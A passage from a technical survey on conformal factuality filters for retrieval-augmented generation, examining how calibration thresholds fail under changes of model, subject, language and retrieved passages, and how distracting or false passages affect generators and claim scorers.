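The main comparison, between the borrowed and the matched set, is harder to interpret. It was meant to test a change in the distribution of claims, but the two sets differ in at least six ways.

| | Borrowed set | Matched set |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | GPT-4 | The deployed open model |
| Text supplied with the question | None | A reference text |
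| Choice of questions | First 50 inputs of each collection | 50 at random |
| Claim splitter | GPT-4 | gpt-5-nano |
| Labeller | Mohri and Hashimoto, using Google | gpt-5-nano, using the reference text |
| Doubtful claims | Subjective claims count as correct, unverifiable ones as false | Unsupported or ambiguous claims count as false |

The borrowed set has 50 answers per collection, each with several claims, so it matches the other set in size, although Chen and colleagues describe it as "50 human-annotated claims", which would cover only a handful of answers. Fifty answers are few enough for chance alone to put long-run factuality several points below the target. The experimenters could redraw the matched set, but there was only one borrowed set per collection, and all three models shared it. The nine combinations of model and collection therefore rest on three sets of 50, and one unlucky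 set would make all three models look bad on that collection.

The reference text could explain much of the result. GPT-4 wrote from memory, and most of its biographies contained invented details. A scorer with access to the person's Wikipedia page should give many of those details low scores, so the highest scores among false claims would be low, as would the threshold. A model that writes with the page in its input makes fewer errors, but they are more likely to be misreadings that resemble the text and score well. A threshold set on GPT-4's answers would then be too low to filter out these errors. If so, the experiment measured the effect of adding retrieval at least as much as the effect of replacing the model. This explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't account for the entailment scorers whose thresholds were too high.

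The labels are another possible cause. The human labels used for calibration were based on whether a claim was true, while gpt-5-nano was instructed to label test claims by whether the reference text supported them. A true claim that the text doesn't mention therefore can't raise the threshold during calibration but counts as an error during testing. Measured factuality could fall for this reason even if the two sets contained identical answers.

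This problem may be worst on MATH-1K, where the drop with Qwen3-4B was large. The reference text for each problem was a summary of prerequisite knowledge written by gpt-5-nano, with no worked solution. For questions with a known answer, the labelling prompt counts a claim as true if the reference supports it or it matches the final answer. A correct intermediate step may meet neither condition. Mohri and Hashimoto, by contrast, judged each step directly.

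*CARE* (2026) tested how labelling errors affect the threshold of a safety filter for medical summaries. The researchers corrupted the calibration labels at random, recalibrated, and measured the result against clean labels over 100 random splits, with an error limit of 15%. When they marked some hallucinations as supported, violations increased only gradually, because many of the affected summaries contained more than one hallucination. When they marked supported statements as hallucinations, the filter only became stricter. By gpt-5-nano's standard, the human labels in the borrowed set would mark some hallucinations as supported, which would push factuality in the direction that Chen and colleagues observed. These errors would not be random, however, and if true but unsupported claims tend to get high scores, these errors could lower the threshold more than the same number of random errors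 would.

Chen and colleagues found that gpt-5-nano agreed with each of two graduate students slightly more often than the students agreed with each other. With three labellers and two possible labels, any claim without a unanimous verdict has exactly one dissenter. The agreement rates therefore imply that gpt-5-nano dissented alone on about 10% of the claims, compared with about 14% and 13% for the students. But all 200 claims came from biographies, so the study provides no evidence about the labels for MATH-1K or NQ-1K. The agreement rates also don't show whether gpt-5-nano was stricter or more lenient than the students, which determines whether a borrowed threshold is too low or too high.

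Two simple checks would help to separate these explanations. gpt-5-nano could relabel the GPT-4 answers by its own standard, and GPT-4 could answer the same questions again with the reference texts. If relabelling closed most of the gap, the original result would mainly reflect how the answers were labelled.

Upgrading a model in deployment can cause the same problem. In the agentic system that Rehman and Yeh tested, one model family writes the answer, decides when to search again, splits the answer into claims and labels them. When they replaced GPT-6 Luna with Llama 3.1 8B, they therefore replaced the labeller too. Before filtering, the two models had almost the same share of fully supported answers on Natural Questions, 65.33% and 64.83%, but each model had labelled its own claims.

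Under any of these explanations, an operator can't trust the threshold from a borrowed calibration set until they have labelled some of their own system's answers, because the borrowed set differs from that system in several ways at once. Having to label those answers removes much of the reason for borrowing a set.

### Moving a threshold between subjects

A rough calculation from Rehman and Yeh's results suggests that a threshold set on easy questions can miss its target on harder ones. Before filtering, 85.33% of GPT-6 Luna's answers were fully supported on TriviaQA, against 65.33% on Natural Questions. In a typical calibration set of 30 TriviaQA answers, 25 or 26 would therefore contain no unsupported claim, and each of these has a calibration number of minus infinity. At an 80% target, the threshold is the 25th smallest number, which is also minus infinity, so the filter deletes nothing.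 On Natural Questions, the same threshold would leave factuality at 65.33%, almost 15 points below the target.

Rehman and Yeh calibrated separately for each collection and model in both of their studies, including the earlier one on multi-hop retrieval, so they did not apply a threshold from one subject to another. The published experiments that do so are on related tasks, and none filters claims in retrieval-based answers. Chen and colleagues come closest to RAG, but they changed the source of the calibration answers and kept the subject the same. They also supplied the reference text directly, so their test involved no search errors.

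Three of the neighbouring studies report numbers:

- *SCOPE* (2026) covers language models that judge which of two answers is better and abstain when they are unsure.
- *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) covers a filter that keeps the opening steps of a chain of reasoning and cuts the rest when the risk of an error becomes too high.
- *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) covers models that answer a question only if their confidence passes a threshold.

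| System | Threshold set on | Applied to | Error limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | RewardBench (easier) | Harder benchmarks | 10% | Error rates up to 20% |
| Judge | Harder benchmarks | RewardBench (easier) | 10% | Error rates of 3.5–6.7% |
| Reasoning filter | Arithmetic | GSM8K | 5% | Error rate of 14.8% |
| Reasoning filter | GSM8K | Arithmetic | 5% | Error rate of 5.1% |
| Selective answering | MMLU | ARC | 10% | 28.8% of questions answered, against 69.5% with ARC calibration |
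| Selective answering | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 10% | No questions answered |

As in the calculation above, a threshold set on easy material is too lenient when the judges move to hard material, and one set on hard material is too cautious on easy material. For one judge model, a threshold set on the MT-Bench benchmark let it decide 35.0% of the RewardBench comparisons with an error rate of 4.9%. A lower threshold would have let it decide more of them and stay within the error limit. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are similarly difficult, and thresholds set on either benchmark kept errors within the limit on the other. A threshold can therefore still work after a change of subject, but the operator can't know whether it does without labels from the new subject.

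The reasoning filter shows the same asymmetry, but in that experiment both the threshold and the function that estimates risk came from the source subject. The 14.8% may therefore come partly from the risk function ranking the GSM8K steps badly. If so, recalibrating the threshold alone would lower the error rate only by cutting more correct steps.

In the selective-answering study, the model stopped answering instead of making more errors. The threshold from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, let one model answer 28.8% of the questions in ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but Qwen and Gemma models answered none. The model also answered nothing when a threshold was transferred between Natural Questions and TriviaQA. This may not show that thresholds cannot transfer between open-ended question sets, as the study concludes, because the model still answered nothing when the experimenters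 added labelled examples from TriviaQA. That suggests its confidence score was too weak to certify any threshold there, borrowed or not. A claim filter that similarly returned nothing would pass an audit that records only factuality.

How much two subjects differ in difficulty depends partly on the model. In *SConU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro exam questions, calibrating on one academic discipline and testing on another. For many pairs of disciplines, the error rate exceeded the limit, even though the limit was a generous 28%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's uneven knowledge. If a model is good at health questions and bad at mathematics, its uncertainty scores in the two subjects will differ widely, and a threshold set on one will be wrong for the other. A model that is strong in both would produce similar scores, so the same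 threshold might work for both. An operator therefore can't assume that two subjects that are similar for one model will be similar for the next.

The same confidence score can also mean different things on different kinds of document. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) tested language models that extracted facts from two kinds of medical text. On drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration, GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident, meaning its extractions were right more often than its scores implied. On radiology reports, models of the same family were overconfident. The paper attributes the reversal to how the documents are written. Drug labels follow a standard format, whereas radiologists write in shorthand and often hedge, and the model would mark a finding as "definitely present" when the radiologist had written only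 that it could not be excluded. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.004 to 0.055 for most sections of the drug labels, and from 0.102 to 0.525 for the radiology reports. A company that extends a filter from product manuals to its engineers' notes may see a similar reversal.

Recalibrating on the new subject is the obvious remedy, but it requires a minimum number of labels. The guarantee in the selective-answering study is that the error rate will stay below 10% with 95% confidence, which is stricter than the average guarantee of an ordinary claim filter. With 25 labelled examples and no errors, the upper confidence limit on the error rate is 11.3%, so no threshold qualifies; at least 29 error-free examples are needed. Under the average guarantee, nine calibration answers are enough to set a finite threshold at a 90% target, though a threshold based on so few is very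 unreliable.

### Moving a threshold between languages

A change of language can affect both the threshold and the scorer. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) studies systems that handle a request automatically when their confidence is high and pass it to a person when it is low. With a single threshold for all languages, these systems automated a larger share of requests in some languages than in others, and translating the inputs reduced the gaps. Speakers of languages in which the system defers more often may wait longer. If many of the deferred requests in one language turn out to have had correct answers, the operator could lower the threshold for that language. But the operator learns this only in hindsight, and has to measure the error rate at the lower threshold before relying on it.

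*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) tests detectors that read a language model's internal activations. For all four language models studied, detectors trained on English data performed significantly worse in other languages than detectors trained and tested on the same language. Training on several languages together removed most of the loss. If a claim scorer gets worse in the same way, new calibration data in the target language can restore the factuality guarantee, but not the lost power.

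## How distracting passages change the answer, and filtering them out first

A filter can miss its target even when the questions, subject and model stay the same, because the retriever may start returning different passages. These passages affect the answer before the claim filter acts on it. For example, if a passage leads the generator to name the wrong film, the filter can at best delete the name, leaving the question unanswered.

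### Kinds of unhelpful passage

A distracting passage is one that does not help answer the question and can mislead the generator or the claim scorer. The shop in the earlier example, here called Northgate, has a 30-day limit on returns. When a customer asks how long she has to return a pair of shoes, the retriever could find any of the following passages, with or without the page that gives the answer.

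| Kind | Example | Possible effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The museum closes on Mondays. | Usually none, but occasionally a different answer |
| On topic, without the answer | Customers need a receipt to return shoes. | The generator declines to answer or guesses from its training data |
| About a similarly named entity | Northgate Outlet accepts returns within 14 days. | "14 days" |
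| Outdated | In 2019, Northgate accepted returns within 60 days. | "60 days" |
| Contradictory | Northgate accepts returns within 60 days. | "60 days", or a report that the sources conflict |

The outdated passage is true, and a careful reader would notice the year. But many old pages have no date, and without one this passage would read exactly like the contradictory one.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines how distracting text affects the internal workings of five small open models. Its running example measures how text placed before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" changes the logit of "Berlin", the raw score from which the model computes that word's probability. Stating the right answer first raises the logit by 4.8. Naming Munich as the capital lowers it by 2.6, and a sentence about computers performing simulations lowers it by almost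 as much, 2.3, though it names no other city. If all other words kept their scores, a drop of 2.3 would cut the odds of "Berlin" by a factor of ten. The single word "Calculator" lowers the logit by only 0.2. A sentence giving Paris as the capital of France raises it by 1.8, because it serves as an example of the task. A passage about another entity can therefore help by showing the form of the answer, but it can also do harm if the model copies its content.

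Kukreja and colleagues trace part of the lost accuracy to a few attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to where the model predicts the next one. When irrelevant text precedes the question, these heads shift some of their attention to it. They then promote words connected with computers and add less support for "Berlin", mainly because they take less information from the question. Blocking about ten heads per model from attending to the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. This requires access to the model's internals.

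### Measuring distraction

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned distraction into a number. They give a model one question and one irrelevant passage, and instruct it to answer from the passage or to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage contains no answer. The score is the probability that the model does not abstain:

distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

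A score near 0 means the model treats the passage as useless, and a score near 1 means it answers anyway. To keep useful passages out of the test, the experimenters excluded any that contained the correct answer or, according to an entailment model, implied it.

One question is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A passage written for the experiment describes the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. This passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. The model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* even though its prompt also contained the correct passage.

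Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote four types of passage for these tests: related facts without an answer, hypothetical situations with a different answer, wrong answers presented as false, and wrong answers presented as uncertain. The last type was the most distracting on average, and related facts were the least. Naming a plausible wrong answer seems to do more harm than just sharing the question's subject.

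Ordinary search results were even more distracting. The irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking had the highest distraction scores, and adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the first results, raised their scores further. Amiraz and colleagues explain that irrelevant passages reach the top because they have features that mislead the search system, and these features also tend to mislead the generator. A better retriever will find the right passage more often, but the wrong passages it also returns may distract the generator more.

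A test of whether the distracting-effect score predicts real errors measured accuracy on Natural Questions with a distracting passage next to the correct one, in both orders. With only the correct passage, seven models scored between 78.5% and 84.1%. Adding a passage with a distracting effect below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and adding one above 0.8 lowered it by 6 to 11 points. Larger models held up somewhat better. With the more distracting passages, Llama-3.3-70B lost 5.9 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 11.1.

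If a model ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory, the score wrongly counts this as distraction. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score to rank passages for the same question. Their accuracy test, however, applies the cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.8 across all questions, so the "hard" group may include questions the model answered from memory. They conclude that distraction is largely a property of the passage, because different models rank passages in much the same order. The scores themselves can still differ widely between models. The passage about the misconception, for example, scored 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

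Training can reduce the harm from distracting passages. After fine-tuning on 800 questions with highly distracting passages, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 32.0% of the Natural Questions for which no passage in the prompt was relevant, compared with 12.8% before training and 21.0% after training on ordinary search results. When a relevant passage was present, it scored 59.8%, slightly below the 62.4% it reached after training on ordinary search results. The extra correct answers came from memory, since the prompt did not contain them. A filter that labels claims by whether the retrieved text supports them would count many of these answers as false, so it could delete more claims from a more accurate generator.

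### Newer models and random text

All the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 270 questions about long PDF documents. The models received the source document alone or with two or four others. The added documents were either on the same topic as the source but without the answer, or taken from the sets chosen for other questions, so that their topic was random. The two kinds were similar in length, so any difference in their effects should mostly reflect the topic.

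| Documents supplied | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Source and 2 on-topic | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Source and 2 random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Source and 4 on-topic | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| Source and 4 random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

Four on-topic documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 5.6 points, and four random ones lowered it by 1.5. This gap of 4.1 points amounts to 11 questions, and it is statistically significant when the two- and four-document results are pooled (p = 0.016). For gemini-3.5-flash, however, four random documents lowered the score slightly more than four on-topic ones. Luo and colleagues ran each condition once, and the on-topic sets were longer, by 11% for two documents and 6% for four. Topic therefore probably has a real but small effect on gpt-5-mini. The experiment does not show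 how these models handle documents that offer a wrong answer.

A model's average accuracy can stay stable while its accuracy on individual questions changes. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of invented words before benchmark questions. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks. After a correction for ordinary variation between runs, its accuracy fell by 10.0 points on the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions where it lost most, and by 12.2 points on the equivalent tenth of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Mistral-Large-3 lost 53.2 points on its worst tenth of GPQA. Gains on other questions offset most of these losses.

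The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was zero, so an operator can't use one model to find the questions on which another is fragile. If the gains and losses cancel, a claim filter may still meet its target, because the target is an average over questions. But each label applies to a particular answer, so the operator can't reuse it for the answer the model writes with other text in its prompt.

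In 2023, Shi and colleagues showed that irrelevant context easily distracts language models in arithmetic problems. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu and colleagues, 2024) compared random passages with on-topic passages that lacked the answer. The on-topic passages lowered answer quality, while the random ones did not, and in some positions improved it.

The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest one reason why random text can help. Any added text disturbs the model's computation, which spoils some right answers and corrects some wrong ones, and for some models it corrects more than it spoils. Invented words, which contained no information, raised the accuracy of gemini-3.1-flash-lite on GPQA by 8.5 points. In a study of GPT-5.4's changed answers on MMLU-Pro, solving the wrong problem made up 21.1% of the errors that disappeared and 6.3% of those that appeared, so the extra text may sometimes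 have corrected a misreading. This explanation may not apply to the 2024 experiments, which used other models and real passages. Random padding is still a poor remedy, because an operator can't predict which answers it will spoil.

### True passages about the wrong thing, and false ones

Passages that offer a wrong answer do far more damage. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares true statements about the wrong entity, date or place with false statements about the right one. Each of its 959 multiple-choice questions has one passage of each kind, and both support the same wrong option. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the true passage might give the wage for 2016, and the false passage would give that same wage as the 2015 figure.

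The test covered six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows how often they chose the wrong option that the distracting passage supported. It counts only questions they answered correctly both without any passage and with the correct passage alone.

| Passages in the prompt | True, but about the wrong entity, date or place | False |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.2% | 75.4% |
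| Correct passage, then misleading passage | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Misleading passage, then correct passage | 1.4% | 38.1% |

Adding the correct passage almost eliminates the harm from a true statement about the wrong year, because the two statements are compatible and only one fits the question. A false statement contradicts the correct one, and the text gives no basis for choosing between them. For the shop, an old returns page is therefore much less risky if it shows its date, provided the retriever also finds the current page.

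The results behind these averages varied widely by model and question type. OLMo-2-13B followed the true but inapplicable passage in 72.8% of cases when that was the only passage provided, compared with about 21% for the other five models. Similarly named entities misled the models most often, in 73.6% of cases, compared with 7.6% for one set of location questions. All the entity questions came from a single source, so its style may explain part of the difference.

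Wang, Chu and colleagues also asked the models, in separate requests, whether each passage applied to the question. The models identified only 62.4% of the inapplicable passages, although every passage stated its date, place or entity. They still chose the wrong option on 20.3% of the questions whose passage they had judged inapplicable.

False content was also the more serious problem in a larger experiment. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) built 182,546 documents from exam questions, with one clean version and twelve corrupted versions for each question. Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.3% of the questions correctly. Clean documents raised this to 98.6%, and documents with a plausible wrong answer lowered it to 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Across the five models tested, false answers did substantially more harm than numerical typos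 or on-topic filler. Each clean document restates an exam question with its answer, so the gain and the loss would probably both be smaller with a real collection.

### How many passages, and in what order

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the answer is among them, but it also brings in more distractors. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) gave an old, small model, Flan-T5-XL, all the passages it needed for multi-hop questions and then added distractors. One distractor lowered performance by more than 26% on questions that needed two passages, and by about 14% on questions that needed three or four. A second distractor lowered it further. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy in a synthetic test also fell as the number of decoy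 entries grew.

The number of passages matters more when they are false. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) altered facts in up to three retrieved passages before giving them to a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. Of the questions the model had answered correctly with the original passages, it failed on 35.7% with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. These failures include refusals as well as false answers. With three altered passages, the model repeated an altered fact in 15.2% of all its responses and abstained in 62.9%. The study used only 37 distinct questions, so these rates are rough.

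Counting bad passages still does not capture how passages interact. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (Shim, Kim et al., 2025) shows cases in which several passages each lead to the right answer alone but lead to a wrong one together. Scoring each passage separately cannot predict this. The paper's retriever is trained on whether the generator's final answer was correct, and it selects a continuous range of passages from the similarity ranking. The range is narrow when a few passages match the question closely and wide when none stands out.

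The evidence on the effect of passage order is mixed. When Iratni and colleagues gave Flan-T5-XL five passages, it produced exactly the right answer 55.7% of the time with the relevant passages at the end, 54.5% with them at the beginning and 53.9% with them in the middle, a spread of under two points. In tests by Wang, Chu and colleagues, putting the correct passage before the false one instead of after it cut wrong choices by 34 points. But the question came before the passages in those prompts, so the advantage could come from being first or from being nearest to the question. An operator who wants to use passage order to improve answers has to measure its effect with the system's own prompt.

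### When the passages do not contain the answer

Retrieved text is sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. Relevant text can be insufficient, as when a question depends on two documents and the retriever finds only one. Many RAG prompts tell the model to abstain in this situation, but this instruction can also make it abstain on questions it could have answered from its own knowledge. Fasolino's model, told to answer only from the supplied text, abstained in all 147 runs when given three true but off-topic passages. With no passages and permission to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% of the same questions correctly. With properly retrieved passages, it answered only 77.6% correctly, because it also abstained when the retriever had missed the relevant page.

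The models that Wang, Chu and colleagues tested obeyed less consistently. An instruction to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to choose "insufficient information", had the following effects:

| Passages in the prompt | Outcome | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but inapplicable passage | Abstained | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| True but inapplicable passage | Chose the misleading option | 29.3% | 15.1% |
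| True but inapplicable passage | Answered correctly | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| Correct passage | Answered correctly | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Correct and false passage | Abstained | 1.7% | 44.5% |

The instruction halved the number of misled answers, but it also removed almost all the correct answers the models had been giving from memory. It lowered scores by more than seven points even when the correct passage was the only one in the prompt.

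Refusals can also inflate a claim filter's measured factuality. A reply such as "not enough information" makes no claim about the subject, so if the splitter extracts nothing from it, it counts as factual, just as an empty answer does. If a retriever starts returning irrelevant passages, measured factuality could then rise while users get fewer answers. Operators can detect this from the non-empty rate, as long as they count refusals as empty.

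### Filtering passages with a guarantee

Distracting passages can be removed before the generator reads them, but simply retrieving fewer passages can reduce accuracy. Iratni and colleagues compared retrieving five passages for every question with retrieving exactly as many as each question needed, a number they knew in advance. On the multi-hop collection MuSiQue, the second method lowered the share of exactly right answers from 14.1% to 12.8%, because necessary passages often ranked too low to be included. Letting a language model choose the passages from a longer list worked better, raising the share from 17.7% to 19.9% with their best reranker.

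Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, use conformal prediction to limit how much relevant text a passage filter throws away. The procedure resembles the calibration of a claim filter:

1. Cut the retrieved documents into overlapping snippets of about 500 characters.
2. For a set of calibration questions, have a labelling model, Llama 3.3-70B, decide whether each snippet supports an answer to its question.
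3. Give every snippet a distance from the question. One version uses 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The other asks GPT-4o to rate the snippet's relevance from 0 to 1 and subtracts the rating from 1.
4. Rank the distances of the relevant calibration snippets and pick the threshold by the same rule as for a claim filter.
5. For a new question, pass on every snippet whose distance is at or below the threshold.

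For a target of 1−α, the guarantee is

P(the filter keeps a snippet | the snippet is relevant) ≥ 1−α,

if the new snippet is exchangeable with the calibration snippets. This is a promise about single snippets. A question that needs three of them would keep all three only 73% of the time at a 90% target, if the losses were independent. The guarantee places no limit on the irrelevant snippets that get through. A filter with random distances would meet the 90% target by keeping about 90% of everything.

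Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on two collections, NeuCLIR and RAGTIME. On both, the share of relevant snippets it kept met or slightly exceeded the target. For NeuCLIR, they also measured answer quality with an F1 score that compares each answer with facts selected by people. Answers based on unfiltered retrieval scored 0.69.

| Target share of relevant snippets | Embedding distance: text removed | F1 | GPT-4o rating: text removed | F1 |
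|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22.2% | 0.72 | 46.5% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 35.0% | 0.70 | 58.0% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 52.8% | 0.68 | 57.8% | 0.68 |

In their summary, Chakraborty and colleagues claim a two- to threefold reduction in text, but the reductions in their table for NeuCLIR range from 1.3-fold to 2.4-fold. The gains in answer quality are also small. They report that the gains at the 95% and 90% targets are statistically significant. With GPT-4o's ratings, however, the filter removed almost the same amount of text at 90% as at 80%, yet the F1 scores differed by 0.02. If two nearly identical filters can differ that much, a gain of 0.01 to 0.03 over no filter is weak evidence of better answers. It is safer to conclude that the generator could do without a third to a half of the retrieved text and answer about as well.

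Chakraborty and colleagues report that a hand-picked cosine similarity cutoff of 0.50 removed 35% of the text and kept only 76% of the relevant snippets on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between questions. At the same 35% removal, the conformal filter with embedding distances kept about 90%. This difference is puzzling because the conformal filter also applies one fixed cosine cutoff to all questions. The two figures may average over different units, or the hand-picked cutoff may use other embeddings. Calibration uses labelled data to choose a cutoff but does not improve the ranking of the snippets, so the large variation between questions probably remains.

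Two related methods apply the guarantee to other stages. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, CONFLARE calibrates the retriever's similarity cutoff, while TRAQ guarantees the correctness of a set of possible answers at the end of the process. TRAQ's guarantee is closer to what a user wants to know, but it applies to a set that may hold several answers, whereas a claim filter has to produce one text.

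### What a passage filter leaves to the claim filter

A filter that keeps relevant passages will often keep the most distracting ones too. The irrelevant passages that mislead generators most are those that rank highest in the search, and a filter based on embedding distance uses the same kind of measure as the search. The page about Northgate Outlet will probably be almost as close to the customer's question as the right page is. The labels make false passages even harder to filter out, because a model that labels snippets by whether they support an answer has no basis for rejecting the undated page with the 60-day limit. If it labels such pages relevant, the guarantee for relevant passages also covers them.

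Losing the correct passage while keeping a misleading one is costly, as a rough calculation with the MisleadQA figures shows. Averaged over both orders, a false passage next to the correct one misled the models in 21.0% of cases, and a false passage alone did so in 75.4%. If a filter always keeps the false passage and drops the correct one 10% of the time, the rate becomes

0.9 × 21.0% + 0.1 × 75.4% = 26.4%.

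The same calculation gives a rise from 0.9% to 3.7% for true passages about the wrong entity, date or place. So a filter with a 90% target can make answers worse unless it removes enough misleading passages to make up for the correct ones it loses.

The passage filter is also vulnerable to distribution shift. A new embedding model changes the scale of the distances, and new users may phrase questions in words that lie further from the documents. In either case, the filter could drop more relevant text than its guarantee allows. The proof of that guarantee requires exchangeable snippets, and even the original experiments meet this condition only approximately. Chakraborty and colleagues kept the calibration and test topics separate, which prevents leakage, but snippets from one topic resemble each other, so at best the topics are exchangeable rather than the individual snippets. They leave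 recalibration under a change of topic to future work.

Adding a passage filter causes a distribution shift for the claim filter that follows it. The generator reads different text and writes different answers, and any claim scorer that compares claims with the retrieved passages also receives different input. The claim filter's old threshold has no guarantee for these answers, even if they are better. An operator should therefore calibrate the passage filter on one set of questions and leave it unchanged, then generate and label answers to a second set with the passage filter running, and calibrate the claim filter on those answers. Using the first set for both steps would tune the system on its own calibration data. With separate sets, the claim filter's guarantee applies to the whole system's output, including answers whose evidence the passage filter has dropped, so the operator doesn't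 have to add the two error rates. This requires a second round of labeling, and another whenever someone adjusts the passage threshold.

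## How extra passages and new domains change the claim scores

Many claim scorers use the same retrieved passages as the generator, so a distracting passage can affect the filter even when the answer stays the same. If the claims and the threshold are fixed and the retriever adds one passage, the effect depends on how the scorer combines passages.

If the new passage raises every claim's score by 0.1, the old threshold lets more false claims through. Recalibration fixes this by raising the threshold by 0.1, which keeps the same claims as before. If the passage instead raises the scores of false claims above those of true ones, recalibration can restore factuality only by deleting more true claims.

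### Similarity scorers

Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, introduced Conformal-RAG, whose embedding-similarity scorer Rehman and Yeh later used. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each passage, the scorer multiplies the similarity to the question by the similarity to the claim, and it keeps the largest product:

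score(claim) = max(0, max over passages d of sim(question, d) × sim(claim, d)).

An extra passage p can never lower a score, because the new score is

max(old score, sim(question, p) × sim(claim, p)),

which is at least as large as the old one. Every claim that passed the threshold before therefore still passes, and others may join it. For a given set of answers, power can only rise or stay the same, and empirical factuality can only fall or stay the same.

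Suppose the answer to the Northgate customer falsely claims that the shop charges a restocking fee, and the filter deletes claims that score below 0.45. Northgate's returns page has an (invented) similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.5 to the claim, so the claim scores 0.40 and the filter deletes it. The retriever then adds a page about Northgate Outlet, which does charge such a fee. This page has a similarity of 0.7 to the question and 0.9 to the claim, so the score rises to 0.63 and the filter keeps the false claim.

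A page stating that Northgate charges no restocking fee could have the same effect. Its wording would be very close to the claim's, and cosine similarity has no separate term for contradiction.

Since a cosine is never greater than 1, the product cannot exceed the passage's similarity to the question. At a threshold of 0.45, a passage with a question similarity of 0.30 can't bring any claim's score up to the threshold. Two negative similarities also give a positive product, but text embeddings rarely produce values negative enough to matter. Random passages should therefore do little harm to this scorer. Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results can do the most harm, and Amiraz and colleagues found that these are also the most distracting for generators.

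The proof applies only if the old passages stay. If the retriever always returns ten passages, a new one pushes out another, and a claim that depended on the lost passage may get a lower score. In Rehman and Yeh's multi-hop system, passages accumulate over up to three searches of up to ten passages each, so the score can be the maximum of 30 products. They recalibrated for this setting, so their results don't show how a fixed threshold would perform. Their scorer also compares every passage with the original question, even if a later search used a rewritten query. A passage about a film director's childhood may be essential to a question that names only the film, yet not be very similar to that question. True claims based on it would score low, which may be one reason the filter kept so few claims.

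The score also partly measures relevance because it uses similarity to the question. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a user asked how soon after a cocktail it is safe to take Tylenol. The answer included a true statement that there is no exact waiting time for alcohol metabolism. The filter deleted this statement because it scored 0.231, below the threshold of 0.257 for a 75% target. It kept a statement about the UK health service's advice on small amounts of alcohol, which scored 0.472. Feng and colleagues consider the deletion useful because the first statement does not address the question, but deleting a true statement still counts as a loss of power.

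On FActScore biographies with an 85% target, Conformal-RAG removed 8.9% of claims, while a baseline that relied on a language model's own knowledge and confidence removed 86.8%. Feng and colleagues note that answers written with retrieved text contain fewer false claims even before filtering. Some of the gap may therefore come from better answers rather than a better scorer.

### Entailment scorers

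Chen and colleagues tested three ways of turning an entailment model's verdicts (supported, contradicted or neutral) into a score. Two compare the claim with each sentence of the reference text separately:

- **Conservative entailment** marks a claim as contradicted if any sentence contradicts it. A claim counts as supported only if at least one sentence supports it and none contradicts it.
- **Average entailment** takes the mean score of all the sentences that are not neutral.

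**Document entailment** gives the model the claim and the whole text at once.

Suppose the Northgate answer contains the true claim that customers have 30 days to return shoes, and that another version says 14 days. The sentence on Northgate's returns page scores 0.95 for the true claim and 0.10 for the false one. The retriever then adds the Northgate Outlet page, with its 14-day limit. A perfect entailment model would treat this page as neutral because it concerns another shop. A model that confuses the two shops would produce the following scores:

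| Claim | Returns page | Outlet page | Average | Conservative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (true) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 | Contradicted |
| 14 days (false) | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.525 | Contradicted |

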